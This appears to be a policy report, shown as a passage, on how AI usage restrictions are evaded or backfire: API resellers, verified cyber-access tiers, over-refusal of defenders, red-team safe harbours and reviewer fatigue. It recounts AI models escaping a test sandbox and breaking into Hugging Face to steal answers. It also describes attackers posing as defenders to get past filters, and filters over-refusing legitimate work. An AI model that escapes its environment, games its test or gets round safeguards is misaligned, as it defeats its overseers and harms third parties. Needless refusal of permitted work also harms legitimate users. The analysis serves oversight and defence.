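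The investigators began with 2,113 papers from two AI conferences in 2024 whose authors had published their code. They found 92 projects that used language models through a programming interface, and 21 of these (about 23%) relied on at least one reseller. They then searched other public code for the same resellers and identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The 187 papers are only those the search found, so they don't show how common the practice is. The 23% figure is a better indication, though only for two conferences in one year.

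#### Failed identity checks

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the resellers. Each offered the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests for a model). To identify the model behind each endpoint, the team sent it a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) failed the check because their answers most resembled those of a model other than the one offered. When the team tried the method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the correctly labeled ones. At that rate, 24 correctly labeled endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

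A failed check doesn't always mean that the buyer got a worse model. Seven of the 11 endpoints resembled a smaller, older or otherwise less capable model than the one advertised. Two sold as GPT-5, for example, resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But the other four endpoints resembled a larger or newer model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Careless routing of requests seems at least as likely as fraud in those four cases, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know any seller's intentions.

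Passing the check doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed, yet they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official service. The team suspects the resellers switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

#### How resellers could corrupt safety research

Safety researchers often test whether an attack can make a named model produce harmful answers. If they access the model through a reseller, they may be testing a different model, or the right model with different settings.

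Zhang and colleagues measured the size of this error by running the same attacks through the official services and the resellers. They scored the answers for harmfulness, with higher scores meaning more harmful. Under one attack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through each reseller. If a research group tested a new defence through one of these resellers and compared the score with the official 0.90, it would report a 26% improvement even if the defence did nothing.

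The error can also go the other way. Under another attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 through one reseller, so a researcher might claim that the attack is twice as effective as it is. That mistake would matter less because both scores are very low.

The audit shows that such errors are possible, but it doesn't show how often they have occurred. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat any of the 187 papers' experiments, and they withheld the titles to protect authors who had no reason to suspect a problem at the time. A team that compares two methods through the same reseller may still correctly identify the better one, as long as the reseller doesn't change models during the comparison.

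In one possible feedback loop, a provider restricts access, researchers turn to resellers, their papers understate a weakness in the provider's model, and the provider leaves the weakness in place. The audit supports the link from restrictions to resellers and shows that using resellers could lead papers to understate a weakness. It provides no evidence that such papers lead providers to leave weaknesses in place, and this link is probably weak because a provider can test its own model directly. The loop should stay on a map only as a hypothesis until someone finds a weakness that a provider left in place because of such a paper.

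#### Regional limits or price

Zhang and colleagues attribute the demand for resellers to high prices, payment barriers and regional limits. A provider needs to know how much each contributes, because a discount won't help someone who isn't allowed to buy. The resellers' prices provide some evidence. The table gives each reseller's price for a model's output as a multiple of the official price in December 2025, using the audit's letters for the resellers.

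| Model | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.62 | 5.10 | 0.80 |

Reseller H charges 9% more for GPT-5 than OpenAI does, so its customers for that model are more likely to be people who can't buy from OpenAI than people trying to save money. They may live in the wrong place or have no accepted means of payment. Most of the authors worked in places such as China where some models aren't officially on sale, which also suggests that regional limits matter.

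Reseller E's 29% discount on GPT-5, however, could attract customers anywhere. Regional limits also can't explain why researchers in China would buy DeepSeek's models from a reseller, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company. They may find it convenient to use one account for many models.

These are advertised prices, though, and the audit doesn't say how much each reseller sold. A better test would compare similar researchers in countries with and without the official services, since the first group faces the price but not the regional limit. Zhang and colleagues recommend academic discounts for that group. For the second, they suggest joint projects in which co-authors in supported countries run the queries.

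Resellers also make it harder for the invented company to learn from attackers. A forum user who writes that a certain wording gets past the company's classifier may have been using a reseller and talking to another company's model. Before engineers retrain the classifier in response to the post, they should have a tester try the wording on the company's own service to check whether the weakness exists there.

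### Restrictions on AI companions

AI companions are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Restricting them raises a problem that restricting adult websites doesn't, because a user may be attached to a particular character that no other service can supply.

Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and many users complained that their companion's personality had changed. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February, which its chief executive presented as a response to their sense of loss. This is the clearest example here of users closing a feedback loop, because their reaction led the company to reverse part of the restriction. The loop was balancing and worked through complaints rather than evasion. The restriction stayed in place for newer users, whose companions had not changed.

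The reversal alone doesn't show how many users left, moved to another app or reduced their use. Measuring that would require records of the same people across several services, like those from the Comscore panel. The records would also have to cover general-purpose chatbots, since these can play a companion if a user asks.

Age limits are harder still to evaluate. In November 2025 Character.AI, another companion service, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. An affected teenager could claim to be older, borrow an adult's account, use a different app or stop having such conversations. A count of restricted accounts would not distinguish between these responses.

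The adult-website percentages can't fill the gap, because they describe adults, and most people can replace a video site more easily than a companion. Attachment could make users less likely to move elsewhere if no substitute seems good enough, or more likely to evade the restriction if they are determined to get a particular character back. Closer evidence about minors comes from Australia, where most young account holders stayed on social media despite the law. Brown and colleagues cite research in which Australian teenagers reported using VPNs to get round it. However, those teenagers wanted to reach their friends, who can move to a new app together.

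If Character.AI staff found teenagers passing as adults and tightened the age checks in response, that would complete a feedback loop. The stricter checks might then drive away some adults, but their departure would be part of the same loop only if it led the company to relax the checks again.

### How much friction deters

A restriction can still reduce use when people can get round it. Visitors to Pornhub had free alternatives a few clicks away, yet a fifth of the covered viewing ended. Time on all adult websites, including those outside the top 25, fell by about 3% in the first month and 8% in the second. Evasion didn't visibly weaken the effect over the two months studied, though users may find more workarounds later.

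The European Commission takes a stricter view in its guidelines, which class any age-checking method that minors can easily bypass as ineffective, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for checking ages online. A regulator may want that standard for services where even a few underage users are too many. But it is too severe as a general test of whether a restriction reduces harm, because a measure that deters one person in five would count as ineffective, just like a measure that deters nobody.

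The 20% figure doesn't carry over to the hacking restrictions. A criminal who expects to make money from a break-in has more reason to persist than someone looking for a free video. But getting useful help from an open-weight model takes more skill and equipment than opening another website. These differences have opposite effects, and the company can't know which is larger without studying its own users.

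Friction can reduce harm even among people who persist, if the substitute they find is less capable. An attacker who pays a reseller for GPT-5 and unknowingly gets a small open-weight model gets weaker help. If 80% of the blocked activity continues but does half as much harm, the restriction keeps 60% of its intended effect, compared with 20% if that activity were as harmful as before. A substitute with fewer safeguards can instead increase the harm done by people who persist.

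Providers also influence how much evasion they face. Lueks and colleagues note that people who don't accept an age check have an incentive to get round it. In most of the states that Brown and colleagues studied, adults who were willing to prove their age to Pornhub had no way to do so, and could continue only by using a VPN or another site. The invented company can avoid this mistake by making verified access quick and asking for no more personal information than it needs. Penetration testers would then have less reason to disguise their requests, and reviewers could be more confident that a disguised request came from an attacker.

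## Restrictions that block defenders, researchers and other legitimate users

In July 2026, safety filters on commercial AI models stopped Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, from using those models to investigate a break-in on its own servers. Its experience resembles that of the hypothetical blocked penetration tester in the dark logic model. Within days, people were citing the incident as proof that such filters help attackers.

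### The blocked investigation at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's systems by an autonomous system of AI agents. Over a weekend, the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal computer clusters. Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours a job that they say usually takes days.

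Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that staff had tried only one hosted model, but Hugging Face's post refers to several. The difference matters a little because if only one model had refused, another hosted model might have done the work.

Five days after Hugging Face's post, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which were taking a test of hacking ability. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and run them without the classifiers it uses for customers. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. OpenAI also said it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which gives approved security staff models with fewer blocks.

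| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Filters blocked the log analysis | Good. Hugging Face reported it first-hand, though it named no provider. |
| The block made staff switch to GLM-5.2 | Good. Staff also liked keeping the attacker's data on their own machines, but they call this a second benefit. |
| The block slowed the response | Unknown. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the failed attempts took. |
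| Hugging Face's complaint got it into the trusted-access programme | Uncertain. OpenAI had another reason to help, since its own models had committed the break-in. |
| Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 led to better open-weight models | None. |

Feedback may have changed a safeguard here, but only for Hugging Face. Filters blocked the company's analysis, it complained publicly, and OpenAI then relaxed its own filters for it. OpenAI's post lists this change among its repairs after the break-in and doesn't mention the blocked analysis. But according to the broadcaster CNA, OpenAI referred reporters to that post when they asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work, so it may also have seen the change as a response to the complaint. A company with the same complaint might have had to wait longer for such access if its intruder had been an ordinary criminal.

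The departure loop begins when legitimate users leave for unrestricted models, which their use then improves, and ends when break-ins lead to stricter filtering. This case shows only the first step. CNA reported that the case added to GLM-5.2's momentum, but this isn't evidence that defenders' use improved the model or that misuse of it rose. Some of the public pressure was for looser restrictions. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

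In a less famous feedback loop with better evidence, refusals led to complaints and then to retraining. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber for approved security researchers, but some of them complained that it kept refusing their requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) presents the model's successor as a response to those complaints. It reports that the new model completed 95.0% of advanced hacking requests on OpenAI's internal test, up from 57.3% for the old one. OpenAI's account of this loop is the only one available.

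### Whether filters favour attackers

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers keep capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Filters block legitimate defence, because it looks like attack.
2. Attackers can get comparable help without filters.
3. Defenders can't replace what they lose as easily as attackers can.

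If all three are true, filters may hinder defenders more than attackers. Sacks and others go further and conclude that providers should remove the filters.

Good evidence supports the first premise, including statements from the providers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions had created friction for good-faith work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

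The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for the second premise than it first seemed. Hugging Face had supposed that its attacker used either a hosted model with defeated safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight one. In fact the model's developer had switched the safeguards off, which a criminal can't ask it to do. CNA also reported that in other recent break-ins, attackers had tricked models into helping by presenting the attacks as defensive work. Those attackers took the trouble to get around a model's filter, which suggests that the model offered something they couldn't get as easily elsewhere. Their success also shows the danger of a filter that lets through anyone who claims to be a defender.

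Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. If attackers can download a capable open-weight model, so can defenders, as Hugging Face did. The model therefore favours attackers only if they can make better use of it. Suppose a filter denies attackers help that would have caused 100 units of damage, and denies defenders help that would have prevented 60. If an open-weight model replaces 80% of the lost help on both sides, the filter prevents 20 units of damage and allows 12 that defenders would have prevented, so it is still worth having. If attackers still replace 80% but defenders replace only half, the filter allows 30 units and does more harm than good.

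Defenders blocked by a model's filters can sometimes run another model themselves. But an attacker can spend months preparing and choose the day, while a defender has to start when the attack is detected. Hugging Face had the machines and staff to run a large model at short notice, but a small clinic has neither. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, which would narrow the gap without changing the filters.

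This was also a single incident, and Hugging Face, which publicised it, has a stake in the debate. Forlini notes that the company's business depends on open models and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already spoken against restricting them. Investigations in which a hosted model helped as intended rarely make the news. None of this makes Hugging Face's account untrue, and the company was more careful than many of the people who cited its post, writing that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

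A provider may be able to recognise defenders by something other than the text of their requests, so even if all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that providers should remove their filters. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that providers should replace a single layer of refusals with control over who gets which capabilities.

### What verified access offers and what it costs

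With verified access, a provider judges a request partly by who sends it. OpenAI began its programme in February 2026 and was expanding it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Hugging Face wasn't yet a member when the filters blocked it, five months after the programme began.

Anthropic's equivalent has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a page of rules for applicants, gives target waiting times. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage hacking challenges five times each under different tiers.

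| Tier | Who may apply | Target wait | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Two days | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | None set | Not reported | Not reported |

The low score for Defense Access is partly intentional, because that tier covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, while simulated attacks belong to the next tier. The test is therefore little evidence of whether a member could analyse a log like Hugging Face's. With Red Team Access, the model still failed 16 attempts that nothing had blocked, because of limits in its own abilities.

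OpenAI's figures show why an analyst should record which safeguard a tier relaxes. Its security programme, Daybreak, has a lower tier, Blue, which removes the filters around the model, and a higher tier, Red, which offers specially trained models. On OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Blue members. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse them.

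The first problem with verification is delay. The intruder at Hugging Face moved through the company's clusters in a weekend, so even a two-day review could have ended too late. Applicants for Red Team Access who qualify for the lower tier get it while they wait, but that doesn't help a penetration tester with a deadline.

Exclusion is harder to fix. A freelance penetration tester who applies as an individual can get Defense Access but not the tier that covers penetration testing. A small testing firm needs an accreditation, an industry listing or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A firm with none of these must have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work. Approval covers only a member's own systems by default, so a firm that works for clients has to apply again. These rules are consistent with the unequal effects the dark logic model predicted, though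 each also makes it harder for a criminal to pass as a tester.

Members and applicants also depend on the provider's discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it reviews applicants for the top tier together with the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that for a time in June 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI said this should not become the norm. That month, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations that had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to one model. Large organisations have staff who can do this lobbying. Anthropic now publishes criteria for its lower tiers, which helps smaller organisations because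 a rejected applicant can at least see what evidence to add.

Members may also have to give up some privacy. Hugging Face was glad that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its machines, whereas Anthropic keeps data from most members to watch for misuse. In late October 2026, OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some were angry because they feared their work would train a competitor. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety lead then said members could still opt out of training and that the data would be used only to prevent abuse. Defenders who don't trust that assurance have a reason to use an open-weight model instead.

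Despite these drawbacks, verified access is probably the best available arrangement for requests like writing working attack code, where helping the wrong person can do great damage. It works poorly for reading the log of a past attack. The investigator supplies the dangerous commands and asks what they did, so an attacker would usually gain little from the answer. Providers could allow much of that work for everyone, without the waiting list.

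### What providers changed between August and December 2026

OpenAI divided Daybreak into its two tiers on 10 August, acknowledging that its filters could block legitimate defensive work. From 1 September it required individual members to log in with hardware security keys. It then extended the programme with a pilot that gives OpenAI's models and training to defenders of water systems and local government. In September it also opened Daybreak to Ukraine, according to *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026).

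Anthropic first tried a design that depends less on judging users. It put its strongest model inside products that scan a customer's code and suggest repairs (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The customer receives the repairs but can't ask the model for anything else. This design suits routine jobs for which someone has already built a product. It would have been less useful to Hugging Face's staff, who had to investigate an attack unlike any they had handled before.

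The three tiers followed on 6 October. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) began offering free security scans to open-source projects and conceded that its earlier work with selected partners had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for a limited number of Red members, with extra identity checks and closer monitoring. Anthropic scheduled stricter Defense Access login rules to start on 15 December.

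Both companies let verified defenders do more while asking for stronger proof of identity. OpenAI's programme existed before the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic had said in June that it was working on a formal one. The incident may have sped up these changes, but showing that would require evidence of what each company was already planning before July.

A stricter check also can't make the programme safe by itself. OpenAI states in its application form for organisations that it does not expect its requirements to prevent all misuse. The invented company should assume that attackers will get some verified accounts through theft or false documents, and keep reviewers watching verified accounts.

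### How ordinary users react to a refusal

Most people a filter blocks by mistake are not security professionals and have no programme to apply to. What they do next affects whether the provider keeps them as customers and hears about its mistakes. So far, researchers know more about how these people feel than about what they do.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate a chatbot's replies. Each person saw eight requests with an assigned motive, half of them harmless and half malicious, which produced 3,840 ratings of request and reply together. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or from someone who wanted to turn the jokes against a group of people. The chatbot either complied fully or gave one of four kinds of refusal:

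- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- an offer of related, safer information;
- a partial answer, which stays general and leaves out anything a person could act on.

In a study by Zheng and colleagues, people liked full compliance best, whatever motive they had been assigned. Among refusals, they preferred partial answers, which cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Yet the nine language models tested rarely gave partial answers, perhaps partly because the reward models that score replies during training often ranked such answers last.

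The study measured perceptions, including how willing people said they were to use the chatbot again, but not whether anyone stopped using it. The participants were playing a role and read replies written in advance, so a refusal had no consequences for them. None of the four topics was computer security.

A partial answer might suit security professionals badly. Zheng and colleagues define it as deliberately vague and say it creates an illusion of compliance. Someone who wants jokes may not mind, but an investigator responding to an ongoing break-in could spend an hour on a vague answer before realising that information had been left out. A flat refusal would have sent the investigator to another tool at once. The company would serve such users better by giving the general information, saying openly that it has left something out, and linking to the application for verified access.

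For a paper at the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, a University of Chicago team led by Lan Gao read the published policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. Users generally said the tools blocked obviously malicious content well. But novelists complained about blocks on violence in historical fiction, and some people found that the same request was allowed on one attempt and blocked on another. Explanations for blocks were often generic, and appeals, where they existed, could be very slow.

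One user was so afraid of setting off arbitrary warnings that they ended up "just not using" the tool. This is evidence that refusals can drive people away, but a collection of posts by people who chose to write about moderation can't show how many leave. The provider's own records may also be misleading, because someone who stops asking produces no more wrongful blocks, so the filter's error rate may improve as wrongly blocked users leave. To measure this effect, the provider would have to follow accounts after a wrongful block and compare them with similar accounts that it didn't block.

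### Safe harbours for people who test safeguards

A filter's mistakes and gaps are easiest to fix when someone reports them. Many of the people best able to find gaps are independent researchers, who do so by trying to make a model misbehave. This looks like an attack to a reviewer, and a usage policy may forbid both in the same words.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the rules AI providers set to deter misuse, and the way they enforce them, discourage good-faith research. Some researchers feared that a provider would suspend their accounts or take legal action if they ran a test or published the results. When researchers hold back, the provider hears about fewer weaknesses, repairs fewer, and leaves more for attackers to find. The rules therefore also weaken the balancing loop in which reports lead to repairs.

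The loss can be large even if every remaining researcher works as hard as before. Suppose ten researchers each have a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness in a month, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If fear of a ban stops seven of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the average wait for a first report rises from about a month and a half to nearly four months. Nobody at the company would notice, because it would also receive no report if the weakness didn't exist.

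Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a provider promises not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows the provider's rules for disclosing weaknesses. Under a technical safe harbour, it also protects those researchers from losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues did not think the providers' own research-access programmes were an adequate substitute, partly because a company that chooses its testers can avoid the critical ones.

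One objection is that attackers would call themselves researchers, just as they have posed as defenders. The legal promise is less risky than protecting accounts, because the provider can judge someone's conduct afterwards and a criminal who never reports anything gets no protection. Protecting accounts may keep a dangerous user online. To limit that risk, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, and that providers could explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal.

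In a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues borrowed more from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws. They recommended a standard form for reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to send a report to every provider it concerns. Sharing reports between providers matters because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model may also work on others.

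The trusted-access programmes of 2026 only partly meet this need. They allow members to test computers and software, and Anthropic's rules admit independent researchers who hunt for flaws. But the exemptions cover using a model to attack other systems, not attacking the model's own safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to members, so a member who tests the remaining filters without separate permission could lose the access their work depends on.

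The invented company could offer researchers separate test accounts, where reviewers don't ban anyone for trying to beat the classifier. It could ask them to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a practice network the company owns, so that a successful trick gives no one a usable weapon. Engineers would then learn which wording worked and why, and could add it to the training examples before forum users find it.

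## Pressure on safety measures inside and between organisations

Staff at an AI company can weaken a safety measure without wanting it to fail. Reviewers get tired, managers focus on targets, employees look for ways around rules that slow them down, and executives worry about competitors. Competition and outside scrutiny can also strengthen a measure.

### Alert fatigue

Suppose the invented company's reviewers miss an attacker, and the attack is reported in the news. Engineers respond by lowering the score at which a conversation enters the review queue. Reviewers now have more conversations to read, and most of the new ones are harmless. They spend less time on each and miss more attacks, so the engineers lower the score again, creating a reinforcing loop.

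Medicine has good records of how people respond to frequent warnings, because prescribing software logs each alert and what the clinician did about it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode, or dismissed, between 49% and 96% of alerts. An override isn't necessarily an error, since a doctor may already know about a drug interaction and have good reason to accept it.

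Ancker and colleagues studied 112 clinicians at community clinics in and around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of them. Those who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share, about 30% less for each additional reminder. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones for the same patient.

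If each extra reminder really caused a 30% fall in acceptance, adding reminders would eventually reduce the total number that clinicians act on. The table illustrates this with an assumed acceptance rate of 40% at one reminder per visit.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 19.6% | 59 |
| 4 | 13.7% | 55 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 48 |

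On these assumptions, the fourth reminder does more harm than good. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit. But the 30% comes from comparing different clinicians, not from tracking how the same clinicians responded to added reminders, and some of the study's other results don't fit simple overload. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

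Evidence on whether people become numb to alerts over time is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that overrides of drug-allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. But *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports no such rise for alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Prescribers overrode between 34% and 40% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. Fatigue therefore doesn't seem inevitable, and it may depend more on an alert's relevance than on how long the alert has been in use.

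The obvious countermeasure is to send fewer, better alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes a system that raised an alert on only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that selectivity caused the high acceptance. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Acceptance improved after a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%.

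The same review goes too far in interpreting Ancker's results as a "dangerous cycle" in which more alerting reduces safety. Ancker and colleagues measured neither patients' safety nor whether overrides lead anyone to add alerts. Their results provide evidence only that more alerts reduce acceptance. The company would need its own records to show that missed attacks lead engineers to lengthen the queue.

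### People overseeing AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents face a similar stream of requests. An agent completes a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask permission before a step. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

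Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study. The participants knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People and the classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands. Of the 116 that auto mode allowed, people blocked six. They would have blocked about 16 if they had caught 13.6% of dangerous commands regardless of what the classifier did. Using both checks would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943, assuming the testers behaved the same way with a classifier in place.

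Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like fatigue, but unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point, part of it may reflect who was still working by then, since people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Anthropic was using the study to justify a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

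This is nevertheless a well-documented case of people's responses to a safeguard leading to a change in it. Users approved prompts reflexively, Anthropic measured this, and from 14 August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Fatigue was one reason for the change, and another was that auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to asking the user. The user may then have to make the hardest decisions about work they have barely followed for hours. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over as machines do more. It resembles the "shifting the burden" pattern, since relying on the classifier can erode the skills people need when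 it fails.

Other experiments suggest that putting a person in charge of the final decision is not enough to prevent discrimination. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so better information about the AI might not have changed their choices.

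Better displays don't always solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Managers who judged the interface by review speed or reviewers' opinions of it would wrongly conclude that it had improved oversight.

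In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend changes to reviewers' jobs as well as to the software. They suggest that organisations rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and avoid giving oversight to people who benefit when an action goes ahead. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

The invented company could add 50 known attacks a month to its review queue. If reviewers caught 45 in January but only 30 in June, managers would know that review had weakened, even if reviewers were clearing the queue faster. The test would work only while the planted attacks looked like real ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge individual employees. Reviewers would then have a reason to learn to spot the planted attacks.

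### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

A weak safeguard can do harm beyond the errors it misses if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for government agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

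Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly flags some claimants as fraudsters. Critics object, and the agency promises that a caseworker will make every final decision. The promise weakens the objection, and the agency buys the software. If caseworkers then approve most of the software's recommendations without much thought, the errors remain, but the agency and the vendor can now blame the caseworkers. The Avola register likewise presents a caseworker's judgement as a safeguard.

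This is a side effect of the oversight policy rather than a feedback loop. It would become a loop if the agency bought more software because oversight seemed to be working, which would give the same caseworkers more recommendations to check and even less time for each.

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. It also warns that this trust is misplaced if the overseers lack competence or have harmful incentives, as they may.

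The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects causes of this bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, telling caseworkers about automation bias won't help much if they have two minutes per case. A legal analysis by Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly warns that EU rules on human involvement may produce oversight in appearance only.

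One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed. On certain tasks, for example, decisions are more accurate when people must choose from a set of options the system proposes. Green also discusses a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff often disregarded mistaken risk scores. Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on similar work, say that to be effective, overseers must want to do the job well, be competent to do it, and work where others reward them for it.

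Another reply is that most of the evidence against human oversight comes from unrealistic settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial verification tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Someone who follows bad advice in an online experiment might be more careful when a real claimant could lose their income, or less careful when 80 more claims are waiting.

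These replies weaken the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but Green's remedy doesn't depend on that claim. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review before adoption. That seems right, because the replies agree that oversight works only in some conditions, and the agency is claiming to have met them. The same standard would suit the invented company, which could test its reviewers with planted attacks before telling customers that humans check suspicious conversations.

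### Targets that replace the goal

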